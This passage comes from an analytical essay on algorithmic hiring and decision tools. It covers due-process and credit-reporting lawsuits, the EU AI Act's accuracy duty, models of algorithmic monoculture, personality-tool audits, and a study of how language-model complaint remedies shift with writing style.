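Smith allowed the first complaint to proceed. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take away someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract can give her a property interest in her job. Before a public employer dismisses such a teacher, it must explain the grounds in enough detail for her to show any error. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that to correct one score, it would have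 to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's scores. Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and had no chance to retest the samples. A federal appeals court had ruled for the controllers in 1982. Smith wrote that if a policy relies on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

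But Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. Due process therefore helps a teacher find a miscalculated score but not challenge a correctly calculated one that has little to do with teaching, so it does not cover the accurate file. It also requires a property interest, which most of the Houston teachers had through their contracts and a job applicant does not have.

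The complaint about relevance failed. The Constitution requires a government practice to be a rational means to a legitimate aim, and a "debatably rational relationship" is enough. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed there was good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith also drew on earlier rulings. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court had upheld Florida's use of a similar model while allowing that it might be a poor one. A Tennessee judge had said it would be truly irrational, for example, to rate a teacher by the test scores of pupils in Arizona or by whether the local baseball team had a winning season. Another Tennessee judge had accepted results at a 68% confidence level because a civil trial needs only 51%. That comparison is mistaken, because a confidence level describes how reliable a statistical method is over many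 uses, while the standard of proof concerns how likely one claim is to be true. Smith concluded that governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

The test is weak by design. Judges apply it to many kinds of laws and policies, and a stricter one would let them replace the choices of elected officials with their own. But a rule needs little more than a conceivable connection to a government goal to pass, and somebody can usually think of one. A city that refused two-column résumés could say that a plain layout shows clear thinking, or that single-column files cost less to process. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that rules which do not help a government achieve its stated goals violate due process, but the Houston ruling shows that very little help is enough. Lederman did better against a similar kind of score because McDonough examined the evidence and explanations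 the state had actually given.

Smith's decision only allowed the due-process claim to go forward, and the parties settled in 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) noted that the method had put teachers of high-achieving pupils and teachers of children still learning English at particular risk of low scores. Lederman had also complained about the risk to teachers of high-achieving pupils.

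### Credit-reporting law and the Eightfold suit

These public-law duties do not bind private employers. However, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires private companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If a person disputes information in her report, the company must investigate. The law firm Orrick (2025) describes a case in which a court let claims proceed over a failure to delete inaccurate, incomplete or unverified information.

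In a case against the credit bureau Equifax, the plaintiffs alleged that a coding error in March and April 2022 had altered some of the credit scores it reported. Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the accuracy duty as not applying to scores. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the judge let the claim continue because the precedents Equifax cited concerned scores that were misleading but correctly reported. The court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement on August 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

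A score that is wrong because of a bug can count as inaccurate. A score calculated from true facts, as its designers intended, is much harder to challenge, even if the design is foolish. The accuracy duty therefore does not cover an accurate file judged by an irrelevant criterion. It may apply if software garbles a two-column résumé and records that the applicant has no work experience, because that record is false and she could dispute it.

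That assumes the Act applies to hiring software, which is the issue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, in a California state court on January 20, 2026. The case is now in federal court. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that the company scraped data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants from zero to five, and that low-ranked candidates were rejected before any person saw their applications. They also allege that applicants could not correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They do not claim that the scores are biased against any group. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that this could be the first suit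 to apply the FCRA to an AI hiring tool.

Eightfold wants the FCRA claims dismissed. In a brief reported on July 9, it said it is a software company that does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). On October 1, Mills (2026) still described the question as undecided in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

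An earlier case gives Eightfold some support. In 2015 a California magistrate judge held that LinkedIn's reference searches, as the plaintiffs had described them, were not consumer reports. Mintz (2015) explains that LinkedIn was protected by an intermediate step, since the searches pointed employers to people who might know a candidate. A score has no such step, because it is itself a judgement of the candidate. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for applying the Act gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to inferring a person's qualities.

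If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute their files, which would be an improvement, but they would not gain a right to be judged on relevant criteria. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". An applicant could easily prove that a job title was wrong, but it is hard to see how she would prove that she is not an introvert. If she is one, the FCRA's accuracy duty does not require anyone to show that introverts do the job worse. Even with correct data, there is still the risk that the legal scholars Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson warned of in a 2016 article on the FCRA: relying on correlations that may not be causal can lead to arbitrary treatment.

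### The EU's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the criterion itself, because it covers the system's performance as well as its input data. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it consistently throughout their working life. A filter that refused a fifth of all qualified applicants because of the layout of their applications might well fail this test.

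But accuracy describes a system's results over many cases. If only 1% of applicants used two columns, a developer could keep the layout rule and still report high accuracy. Consistency has the same limit, since a tool could have the same error rate every month while misjudging different people each time. The duty therefore covers the accurate file only when the irrelevant criterion causes enough errors to show in the overall figures. It also falls on the developer and does not by itself give a rejected applicant a claim.

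Narayanan credits the Act with a comprehensive approach to accountability but wonders whether companies will respond with "compliance theater". National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for recruitment software now begin on December 2, 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can tell how companies respond.

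## The view that a shared algorithm is not objectionable in itself

Creel and Hellman excuse one employer's useless filter but object when a whole field shares it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing is the problem. Their *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* examines the objections that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of a field, that it gives applicants too little or too much control over their prospects, and that it wastes information. They reject the objection about exclusion and think that control gives reasons both for and against a shared algorithm. They accept that the objection about information can favour polyculture, a market in which each employer uses a different algorithm, but think a better-designed shared algorithm could do as well.

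### The premise about exclusion

Hedden and Raghavan argue that employers who share an algorithm do not leave more people without a job. Critics of monoculture usually reason that they do, because an applicant refused by one employer will be refused by the rest. Hedden and Raghavan imagine firms that hire in turn, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If the firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking.

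If the number of jobs is fixed, 90 separate algorithms exclude as many people as a shared one. A candidate doesn't have to be in the bottom ten on every list to be excluded. They can come second on all 90 and still get no job, if a different person tops each list. The intuition that separate algorithms exclude fewer people comes from imagining a fixed pass mark, such as 70 out of 100, above which every employer hires. Ten independent scores would then give an applicant ten chances to pass, but more people would pass in total, so the intuition depends on polyculture creating jobs.

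Hedden and Raghavan make a similar reply about groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but separate ones still could, because people can go unhired without coming last on any list. They add that discrimination is easier to find when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they depend on dozens of rankings and the order in which firms hire.

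Creel's argument is about screening, where software decides which applications a person will read. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past the screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some interview practice and confidence. They also argue that people who are screened out did have a chance, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. The comparison suits an applicant who lost on her qualifications, but it is less convincing when the software rejects a file for its two-column layout, because that applicant's qualifications never counted. The difference between passing a screen and getting a job also affects how to read the evidence, since the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied cover a vendor's screens, not who was unemployed afterwards.

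A shared ranking might still leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they again hire A and C, and B is still out of work. But Hedden and Raghavan assume the algorithm responds to the right things. An applicant who gains a degree but keeps her two-column résumé template will face the same layout filter again.

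Their argument refutes the claim that sharing must leave more people jobless, at least when the number of jobs is fixed. It is a weaker reply to Creel and Hellman, who worry about even one person whom the tools persistently misjudge. Suppose the ten employers in the earlier example have 40 jobs each. Then 600 of the 1,000 applicants will go without a job whether or not the employers share a filter. If they share the layout filter, the 600 will include all 200 people with two-column résumés, however good they are. If each employer has its own quirk, a strong applicant rejected by one firm can succeed at another, so more of the 600 will be people with weaker qualifications and fewer will be jobless for an irrelevant reason.

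### When sharing reduces the number of jobs filled

The number of jobs filled may depend on whether firms share an algorithm. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that can interview only a limited number of people and have one round of hiring. Suppose ten firms can interview ten people each. If they all trust the same scores and interview the same ten people, they will fill at most ten jobs in total. If they instead interview 100 different people, of whom 80 pass, they will fill 80.

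Firms have a reason to avoid candidates whom many rivals are interviewing, and Baek and colleagues show that if each firm responds sensibly to the others, the result is close to the best possible. A firm might interview the top and third tenths of the ranking and skip the second. But it needs to know how many rivals are interviewing each candidate, and it might need hundreds of hiring attempts to work this out from its own record. Baek and colleagues therefore want hiring platforms to publish the information. Hedden and Raghavan mention this kind of congestion as a small caveat, but it is an exception to the premise their reply about exclusion depends on.

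### Too little control, or too much

Hedden and Raghavan say the objections about control have come up in conversation more than in print. Someone rejected by one firm can normally improve her application and practise for the next interview, but not if a central platform scores her once and sends the result to everyone. Hedden and Raghavan answer that such a platform is a bad monoculture, and that a better one would let new effort change the score.

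The extra control that polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, gives applicants may not always be desirable. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show that sending more applications improves an applicant's chances when firms judge independently, because each application brings a new score. When firms share a score, extra applications don't help, which protects people who can't afford many. Applying to an American college can cost $100, and students who sent 15 or more applications through one common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. However, a shared score also prevents someone who was scored wrongly from overcoming the mistake by applying to more firms.

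The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives all applicants the same target, so they may learn to raise their scores without becoming any better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a crude shared algorithm could encourage this, but an applicant facing many algorithms might also pick one firm and concentrate on gaming its test. They suggest averaging the scores from several algorithms, so that a trick that works on only one has little effect on the average, while real improvement raises every score.

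Their example of college entrance tests shows how sharing can help some people and hurt others. If half the colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, a student with the time to prepare for both can compete in two pools. If every college accepts either test, a student can prepare for one and apply anywhere, but students with the time to prepare for both lose their advantage.

If ten employers share a filter that rejects applicants for something irrelevant, such as résumé layout, an applicant who discovers the fault can fix it once and become eligible at all ten, whereas she would need ten fixes if each employer's filter had a different fault. But she has to discover the fault first, and she can learn very little from ten identical refusals about what to change.

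### How a better tool can produce worse hires

The strongest case against sharing an algorithm concerns accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person. The candidates differ in value, and both firms would agree on the true order if they could see it. Each firm can use either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's tool, which gives every customer the same ranking. The tool makes errors, but fewer than a recruiter does. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

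One way to describe the errors is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

P(ranking) = φ^(−d) ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The recruiters have φ = 2, so each additional pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The tool has φ = 2.2. A recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool 60%. A firm hiring alone would expect a candidate worth 1.429 from its recruiter and 1.478 from the tool, so it should buy the tool.

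With two firms, the average value of a firm's hire depends on what both of them use:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The shared tool | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Whatever the rival does, this firm does better with the tool. The rival faces the same choice, so both buy it and each gets 1.239. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have got 1.241. Together their hires are worth 2.478 instead of 2.483, even though both switched to a more accurate method.

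The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. With the tool, that firm expects to lose 0.054, while the firm that hires first expects to gain 0.049. The first firm takes the top candidate on the tool's list, so the second gets the next name. With its own recruiter, the second firm gets that recruiter's first choice whenever the two recruiters disagree about who is best. A recruiter's first choice is better on average than the second name on a list, even when another recruiter preferred somebody else. Consulting the tool again adds no information, because it returns the same list with the same mistakes. The two firms' combined total is highest, at 2.509, when one uses the tool and the other a recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter then has a reason to switch to the tool.

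### What the result needs

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two main conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, since that rival is more likely to leave good candidates available. They also assume that greater accuracy improves a firm's choice and eventually brings its ranking to the true order. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate tool that both firms would rationally adopt even though this would make their hires worse overall.

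Not every better tool does harm. In the example, raising the tool's φ from 2.2 to 2.25 brings the total to 2.489, more than the recruiters achieve. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the errors follow a Gaussian or Laplace distribution, but they can fail for 15 candidates with Laplace errors. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference, because the next name on an old list is as good as the first available name on a new one.

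The losses in these examples are small, about 0.2% in the one above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own cases, which has three candidates and Gaussian errors. Larger losses are possible in principle. If a bad employee can cost more than he produces, a shared tool can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage when each firm chooses its source of advice selfishly. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon.) If no hire has negative value, the firms' hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof looks at the people the firms would have hired under that arrangement. If earlier firms have already hired people who account for at least half of that value, the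 bound is met. Otherwise more than half is still available, and firms that were doing worse than that would switch to the advice that leads them to it.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, though a guarantee of half would not reassure an employer much by itself. Half is the worst case, and Hedden and Raghavan expect ordinary losses to be far smaller. The guarantee also requires that a ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It weakens as rankings become systematically biased against some candidates, and with extreme bias the loss has no limit.

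### Who gains and who loses in a large market

Peng and Garg extend the comparison to many firms and let applicants have preferences too. Each applicant has a true value v, but firms see only v plus an error. Under a shared algorithm every firm sees the same error, X. Under separate evaluation each of m firms sees its own, X₁ to Xₘ. Firms make offers to everyone above a cut-off, which settles at the level that fills the available jobs, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant therefore gets a job if

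- with a shared algorithm: v + X > shared cut-off
- with separate evaluation: v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > separate cut-off

The separate cut-off is higher, because applicants have many chances to reach it and the number of jobs is the same.

Firms do worse under the shared algorithm. If very large errors are rare enough, the best of an applicant's many scores reliably indicates her value. A large market with separate evaluation therefore hires almost exactly the right people, even though each firm judges badly. Adding firms does not correct an error they all share. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 jobs, almost everyone hired under separate evaluation came from the stronger half of the applicants. The shared algorithm hired some of the weaker half and left some strong applicants without jobs.

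Applicants who get jobs benefit when firms share an algorithm. Anyone above the shared cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take her favourite. With separate evaluation, she may get only one offer, from a firm near the bottom of her list. In Peng and Garg's main model, where applicants' preferences are evenly spread, everyone hired under the shared algorithm gets their first choice. When applicants mostly want the same firms, they can't all get their first choice, but in simulations those hired under the shared algorithm still got firms they ranked higher, on average, than those hired under separate evaluation did.

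A shared algorithm therefore makes a strong applicant more likely to get her first-choice job, but also more likely to get no job at all. Whether she should want it depends on how much she fears being out of work. Some weaker applicants benefit more clearly, because a single lucky score can get them a job that separate evaluators would almost never have given them.

The benefit of separate evaluation depends on the kind of errors firms make. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that if huge errors are common enough, an applicant's best score mostly reflects a lucky error, and hiring approaches random selection as the number of firms grows. The benefit also assumes that firms make different mistakes, but accuracy can matter more than variety. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), firms hired worst when they all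 used one randomly chosen model. They hired best when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen ones.

Sharing an algorithm can also create a difference between groups that no single employer's figures would show. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, consider groups whose scores are equally good at every college but more closely correlated across colleges for one group than for another. The correlation might be higher for a group that takes standardised tests more often, or on which an algorithm has better data. Suppose each of two employers makes offers to half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00 at both. If the employers' scores for group A are identical, both refuse the same people, and 50% of the group get no offer. If their scores for group B are independent, only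 25% get no offer.

Castera and colleagues describe group B's advantage as an "independent second chance". They also find that when the colleges' scores for one group agree more closely, the cut-offs fall and more people in every group get their first choice. They prove the underlying claim about cut-offs for two colleges, and for more colleges under symmetry conditions.

### Pooling the information instead

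Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate evaluation can be more accurate, but they think the models overstate its advantage because real evaluators make many of the same mistakes. Managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A firm also has an incentive to look for good people whom a shared algorithm has missed.

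Their most interesting reply is that a single shared algorithm can combine many different ones, if a vendor averages their scores and gives every firm the result. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this pooled score chose the best people, separate evaluation came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. The pooled score did best because every decision used all the information, whereas separate firms each used only part of it. Creel and Hellman instead recommend random ensembles, which preserve the disagreement between models by drawing one of them each time.

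Averaging would reduce some arbitrary faults. If one algorithm in ten marks down two-column résumés, the penalty in the pooled score is a tenth as large. But a fault that all ten share would remain, and anyone it puts just below the cut-off would still be rejected everywhere. Pooling is also expensive. If one firm uses a personality test and another searches social media, a vendor would have to do both. Copying the independent judgements of hundreds of hiring managers would mean asking all of them, which, as Hedden and Raghavan admit, might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

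They think the most compelling objection is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may rate the profile as poor and stop showing it, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Suppose users choose repeatedly between two options and always pick whichever has done better so far. An unlucky start can make them abandon the better option for good. If one group of users does this with probability p, then k groups that start from the same evidence but learn separately will all do it with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.2, the probability is 20% for one group and 0.8% for all of three groups. As long as one group sticks with the better option and another with the worse, an observer who sees all the results can eventually tell which is better.

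The problem is smaller in hiring, because two firms can't hire the same person and have to try others further down the list. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate evaluation still beat an ordinary shared algorithm. A shared algorithm that started with everyone's information lost much less value than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as separate evaluation. But the simulation let every firm see how well every other firm's employees performed, which real firms rarely can. They also note that large platforms already experiment by showing some lower-ranked results.

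### The comparison with human judges

Before employers shared software, they relied on people, whose judgements vary. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which pathologists rated the same biopsy twice, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect consistency. When software experts estimated twice how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71%. Other studies found that people disagreed with one another about criminal sentences, job performance and conference papers. In the abstract of a talk, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) sees a benefit in this inconsistency, since human mistakes usually vary while a shared model may reject the same person repeatedly.

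A shared tool can make fewer mistakes than recruiters do and still leave more qualified applicants refused by every employer. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants, recruiters wrongly refuse 30%, and each applicant applies to ten employers. If all ten employers use the tool, the same 10% are refused everywhere. If they use recruiters whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if 5% of qualified applicants have an accent that leads every recruiter to refuse them, about 5% are refused everywhere, even if the remaining mistakes are independent and the recruiters' overall rate stays at 30%.

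| For qualified applicants | Shared tool | Independent recruiters | Recruiters with a common prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful refusals in ten applications | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Share refused at least once | 10% | 97% | 96% |
| Share refused by all ten | 10% | 0.0006% | 5% |

The tool is much more accurate overall. It wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants, while the recruiters wrongly refuse nearly all of them at least once. But the unluckiest applicants do worst under the tool, because it refuses them every time. The recruiters' shared prejudice removes most of their advantage for these people. Accent is also likely to follow national origin, so exclusion based on it would be directional.

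A reform can improve the answer to one of these three questions while worsening the answer to another. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of jobs does not settle any of them, because it is about how many people go without work, not whether they are the right people.

"The worst-off applicant" is ambiguous. A qualified person whom a shared tool misjudges should prefer independent evaluators. A weak candidate whom accurate evaluators would all refuse may prefer the shared tool, since its one mistake could be in her favour. Accurate, independent evaluators could leave the weak candidate out of work year after year, which is why Hedden and Raghavan suspect that accurate polyculture might increase inequality over time. Under Creel and Hellman's theory, the qualified applicant matters more, because excluding her serves nobody's purposes. Someone who cares mainly about the harm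 of unemployment has less reason to favour her.

Employers can also combine people and software, but doing so may reduce the variety that makes human judgement useful. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then revise their estimates. Those who saw an algorithm's advice became more accurate and agreed with each other more than those who simply reviewed their own answers. Hiring differs from pricing apartments, but recruiters at ten firms who see the same vendor's score may likewise make fewer mistakes of their own while repeating more of the vendor's.

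## How often irrelevant details change a decision

The harm a vendor's score can do when ten firms share it depends on how often irrelevant details change the score. Researchers have found that such details change from about 3% to more than 40% of decisions, depending on the study. The results vary partly because the studies test different systems and partly because some look only at close cases.

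### Two personality tests

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that inferred an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both scored people on the four traits of the DiSC model: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. An employer could rank applicants by how closely they matched an ideal profile, although DiSC's website advises against using the model to screen applicants.

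Between November 2020 and September 2021, the auditors ran files from 94 volunteers through the two products. They changed an irrelevant detail and checked whether the scores still ranked the volunteers in the same order, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. They did not check whether the scores described the volunteers accurately. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, a standard textbook on psychological measurement sets 0.90 as the "bare minimum" and 0.95 as the desirable level.

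Crystal accepted a résumé as either a PDF or plain text. The correlation between scores from the two formats was 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, 0.91 for conscientiousness and 0.92 for steadiness. The format almost certainly caused the differences, because the same text always got the same scores, even a month later. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen applicants swap places when the format changes is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. For dominance, that is about one in five. Crystal's median scores hardly changed between formats, so an employer who compared only averages would not have noticed the differences.

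Humantic AI gave nearly the same scores to PDF and Word files, but its scores changed substantially when the auditors added the volunteer's LinkedIn address to the résumé. The correlations between scores with and without the address ranged from 0.08 to 0.69. The two runs were four months apart, which may explain some of the difference, though scores for unchanged résumés had correlated at 0.96 or higher over one month. The more likely reason, the auditors found, is that when a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the system ignored the résumé and scored the LinkedIn profile. It then used that profile whenever the same email address appeared again, even on a page that was otherwise blank. When one volunteer listed referees' contact details, the system linked a referee's email address to the volunteer's profile.

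Crystal's scores differed most between a person's résumé and their LinkedIn profile. Scores produced from the two on the same day had correlations between 0.23 and 0.53.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A person's dominance does not depend on which document a computer reads, so when two scores for it differ, at least one is wrong, and nobody needs to know the true value to see that. Suppose A and B are the two scores, and their errors are unrelated. Then:

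corr(A, B) = corr(A, trait) × corr(B, trait)

If the left-hand side is 0.23, at least one of the scores has a correlation with the trait of no more than √0.23, or 0.48. Errors that both scores share would lower this ceiling. For the two file formats the ceiling is √0.82, or 0.91, so the format test alone shows that Crystal's dominance score was too unstable for decisions about individuals, but not that it was worthless. Nor would a stable score necessarily be valid, since a program that scored dominance by height would be perfectly stable and still invalid.

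A résumé and a profile contain different information, as Crystal could point out, but both vendors let employers rank people scored from one source against people scored from the other. A more serious limit is that Rhea and colleagues tested the personality scores, not the "job fit" scores built on them, so nobody knows how many hiring decisions the faults changed.

Both companies now sell mainly to sales teams. By November 2026, Humantic AI's homepage advertised "buyer intelligence", including personality profiles of potential customers, and did not mention the audit. A summary on its site in July still listed recruiting teams among its users. Crystal markets its profiles mainly for meetings and sales, though it also quotes a human-resources director who praises its role in her company's hiring. The audit is five years old, so its figures may not describe the current versions of either product.

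### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

Priest's November 2026 study of consumer complaints is the best evidence because it separates the effect of writing style from the effect of rewording itself. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote all 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three social positions. This produced 72,000 texts. Priest fixed the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on complaints not used in the earlier exploratory work.

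The systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, both old models by now, each named one remedy for each text it had written. The third system, Jev, gives each remedy a probability. Priest counted Jev as awarding money when the probability of that remedy was above a cut-off, set so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model it was being compared with.

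Any two versions of a complaint differ in wording as well as style, and a system may also give different answers to the same complaint. Priest therefore measured these other sources of variation directly in Jev, using the share of probability that would have to move between remedies to make two sets of answers the same.

| What changed between the two scorings | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 0.021 |
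| The order of the three remedies, reversed | 0.058 |
| The wording, in the same style | 0.091 |
| The wording and the style | 0.092 |

Jev's answers varied mainly because versions of a complaint with the same meaning used different words, and hardly at all because one version sounded older or better educated than another. In a fuller breakdown, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation between versions. Which model did the rewriting accounted for 47%, the wording of the individual rewrite for most of another 39%, and the order of the options and random noise for most of the remaining 12%.

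Priest also checked that the systems' decisions depended on the content of the complaints, since a system that ignored the text would look fair. One set of edits added a documented bank error that had cost the writer a specific sum, and another made the problem the writer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second. Across the three systems, changing these facts had 49 to 387 times the effect of the largest style gap.

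### Small gaps and unsteady awards

Complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer got slightly more generous remedies, while the place a style suggested made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest gap in monetary awards, 0.47 percentage points in favor of college-educated styles, for an impact ratio of 0.947. All the other ratios were also above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from the exploratory work, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low social positions, with a ratio of 0.917. These gaps are small, but chance does not explain the general pattern. Nine of the 12 differences Priest had predicted appeared in the new complaints.

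Individual decisions varied much more. The last column of this table gives the chance that a version of a complaint that won money would have lost it in another of the 36 styles. It is calculated from the two columns just before the share of split complaints.

| System | Versions awarded money | Two versions disagree about money | Complaints with a split outcome | Award lost in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
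| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 3.3% or 2.6% | 10.0–12.6% | 19% or 11% |

These disagreement rates look low partly because most complaints win no money however they are worded. More than a fifth of the awards that GPT-4o-mini did make depended on the wording. The share of split complaints is higher than the disagreement rate because a complaint is split if even one of its 36 versions gets a different decision, although two versions picked at random would then usually get the same one. In GPT-4o-mini's split complaints, two versions got different decisions about 26% of the time, roughly what a split of five against 31 would produce.

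Priest rightly warns against using these percentages to rank the two harms. A gap of half a point that always goes against less educated writers can add up, since the same people may face it again at other banks and insurers. A flip may go in the writer's favour next time, but it can also cost someone a whole refund.

Nobody knows which of the conflicting decisions were right, because Priest had no independent judgement of what each complaint deserved. The styles were a language model's imitations of how groups write, and real complainants may write differently.

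Some of the disagreement might be justified if the rewrites had changed the facts. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%. They seldom flagged the same ones, so the true rate is uncertain. Excluding every rewrite that either model flagged, or in which a dollar amount had changed, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on the 40 sampled complaints from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. Altered facts therefore seem to explain little of the instability, although the sample was too small to rule out a larger share for Jev.

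### Why a standard style did not help

The gaps between groups seemed to come mainly from vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, so Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style before the systems decided. On a scale where no action is 0, a correction is 1 and money is 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell from 0.031 to 0.002 (94%), and its gap between high and low social positions fell from 0.024 to 0.003 (87%). GPT-4o-mini still responded to the facts as strongly as before.

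The result is less impressive for money alone. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the class gap only about halved, from 0.80 to 0.42. Chance could account for what remained of either gap. A check on 100 complaints, with all the decisions made afresh on one day, was too small to confirm the improvement. The same treatment overcorrected in Jev, which had slightly favoured older and better-educated styles and now slightly favoured younger and less educated ones. An employer or bank that adopts such a fix would have to test it on its own system.

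Rewriting complaints in a standard style hardly made individual decisions more stable. The average difference between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 in GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, and did not change in Jev. Priest's explanation is that each rewrite is itself a new wording, so 36 versions of a complaint become 36 slightly different plain texts. Rewriting removes what versions in the same style have in common, which was a tiny part of the variation in Jev, but leaves the accidental differences in phrasing that made up most of it.

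Averaging did a little better. Priest had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) and averaged the three results. That cut the average difference between versions by 18% in GPT-4o-mini and 19% in Jev, partly because an average of any three decisions varies less than a single decision. But each complainant has to receive one remedy, and a majority vote among the three results reduced the share of version pairs that disagreed about money only from 4.1% to 3.6% in GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% in Jev, while taking three times as much computing. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options had even less effect, giving 3.2% instead of 3.3%. When a complaint is near the cut-off, even a small remaining difference can move it to the other side and change the whole outcome.

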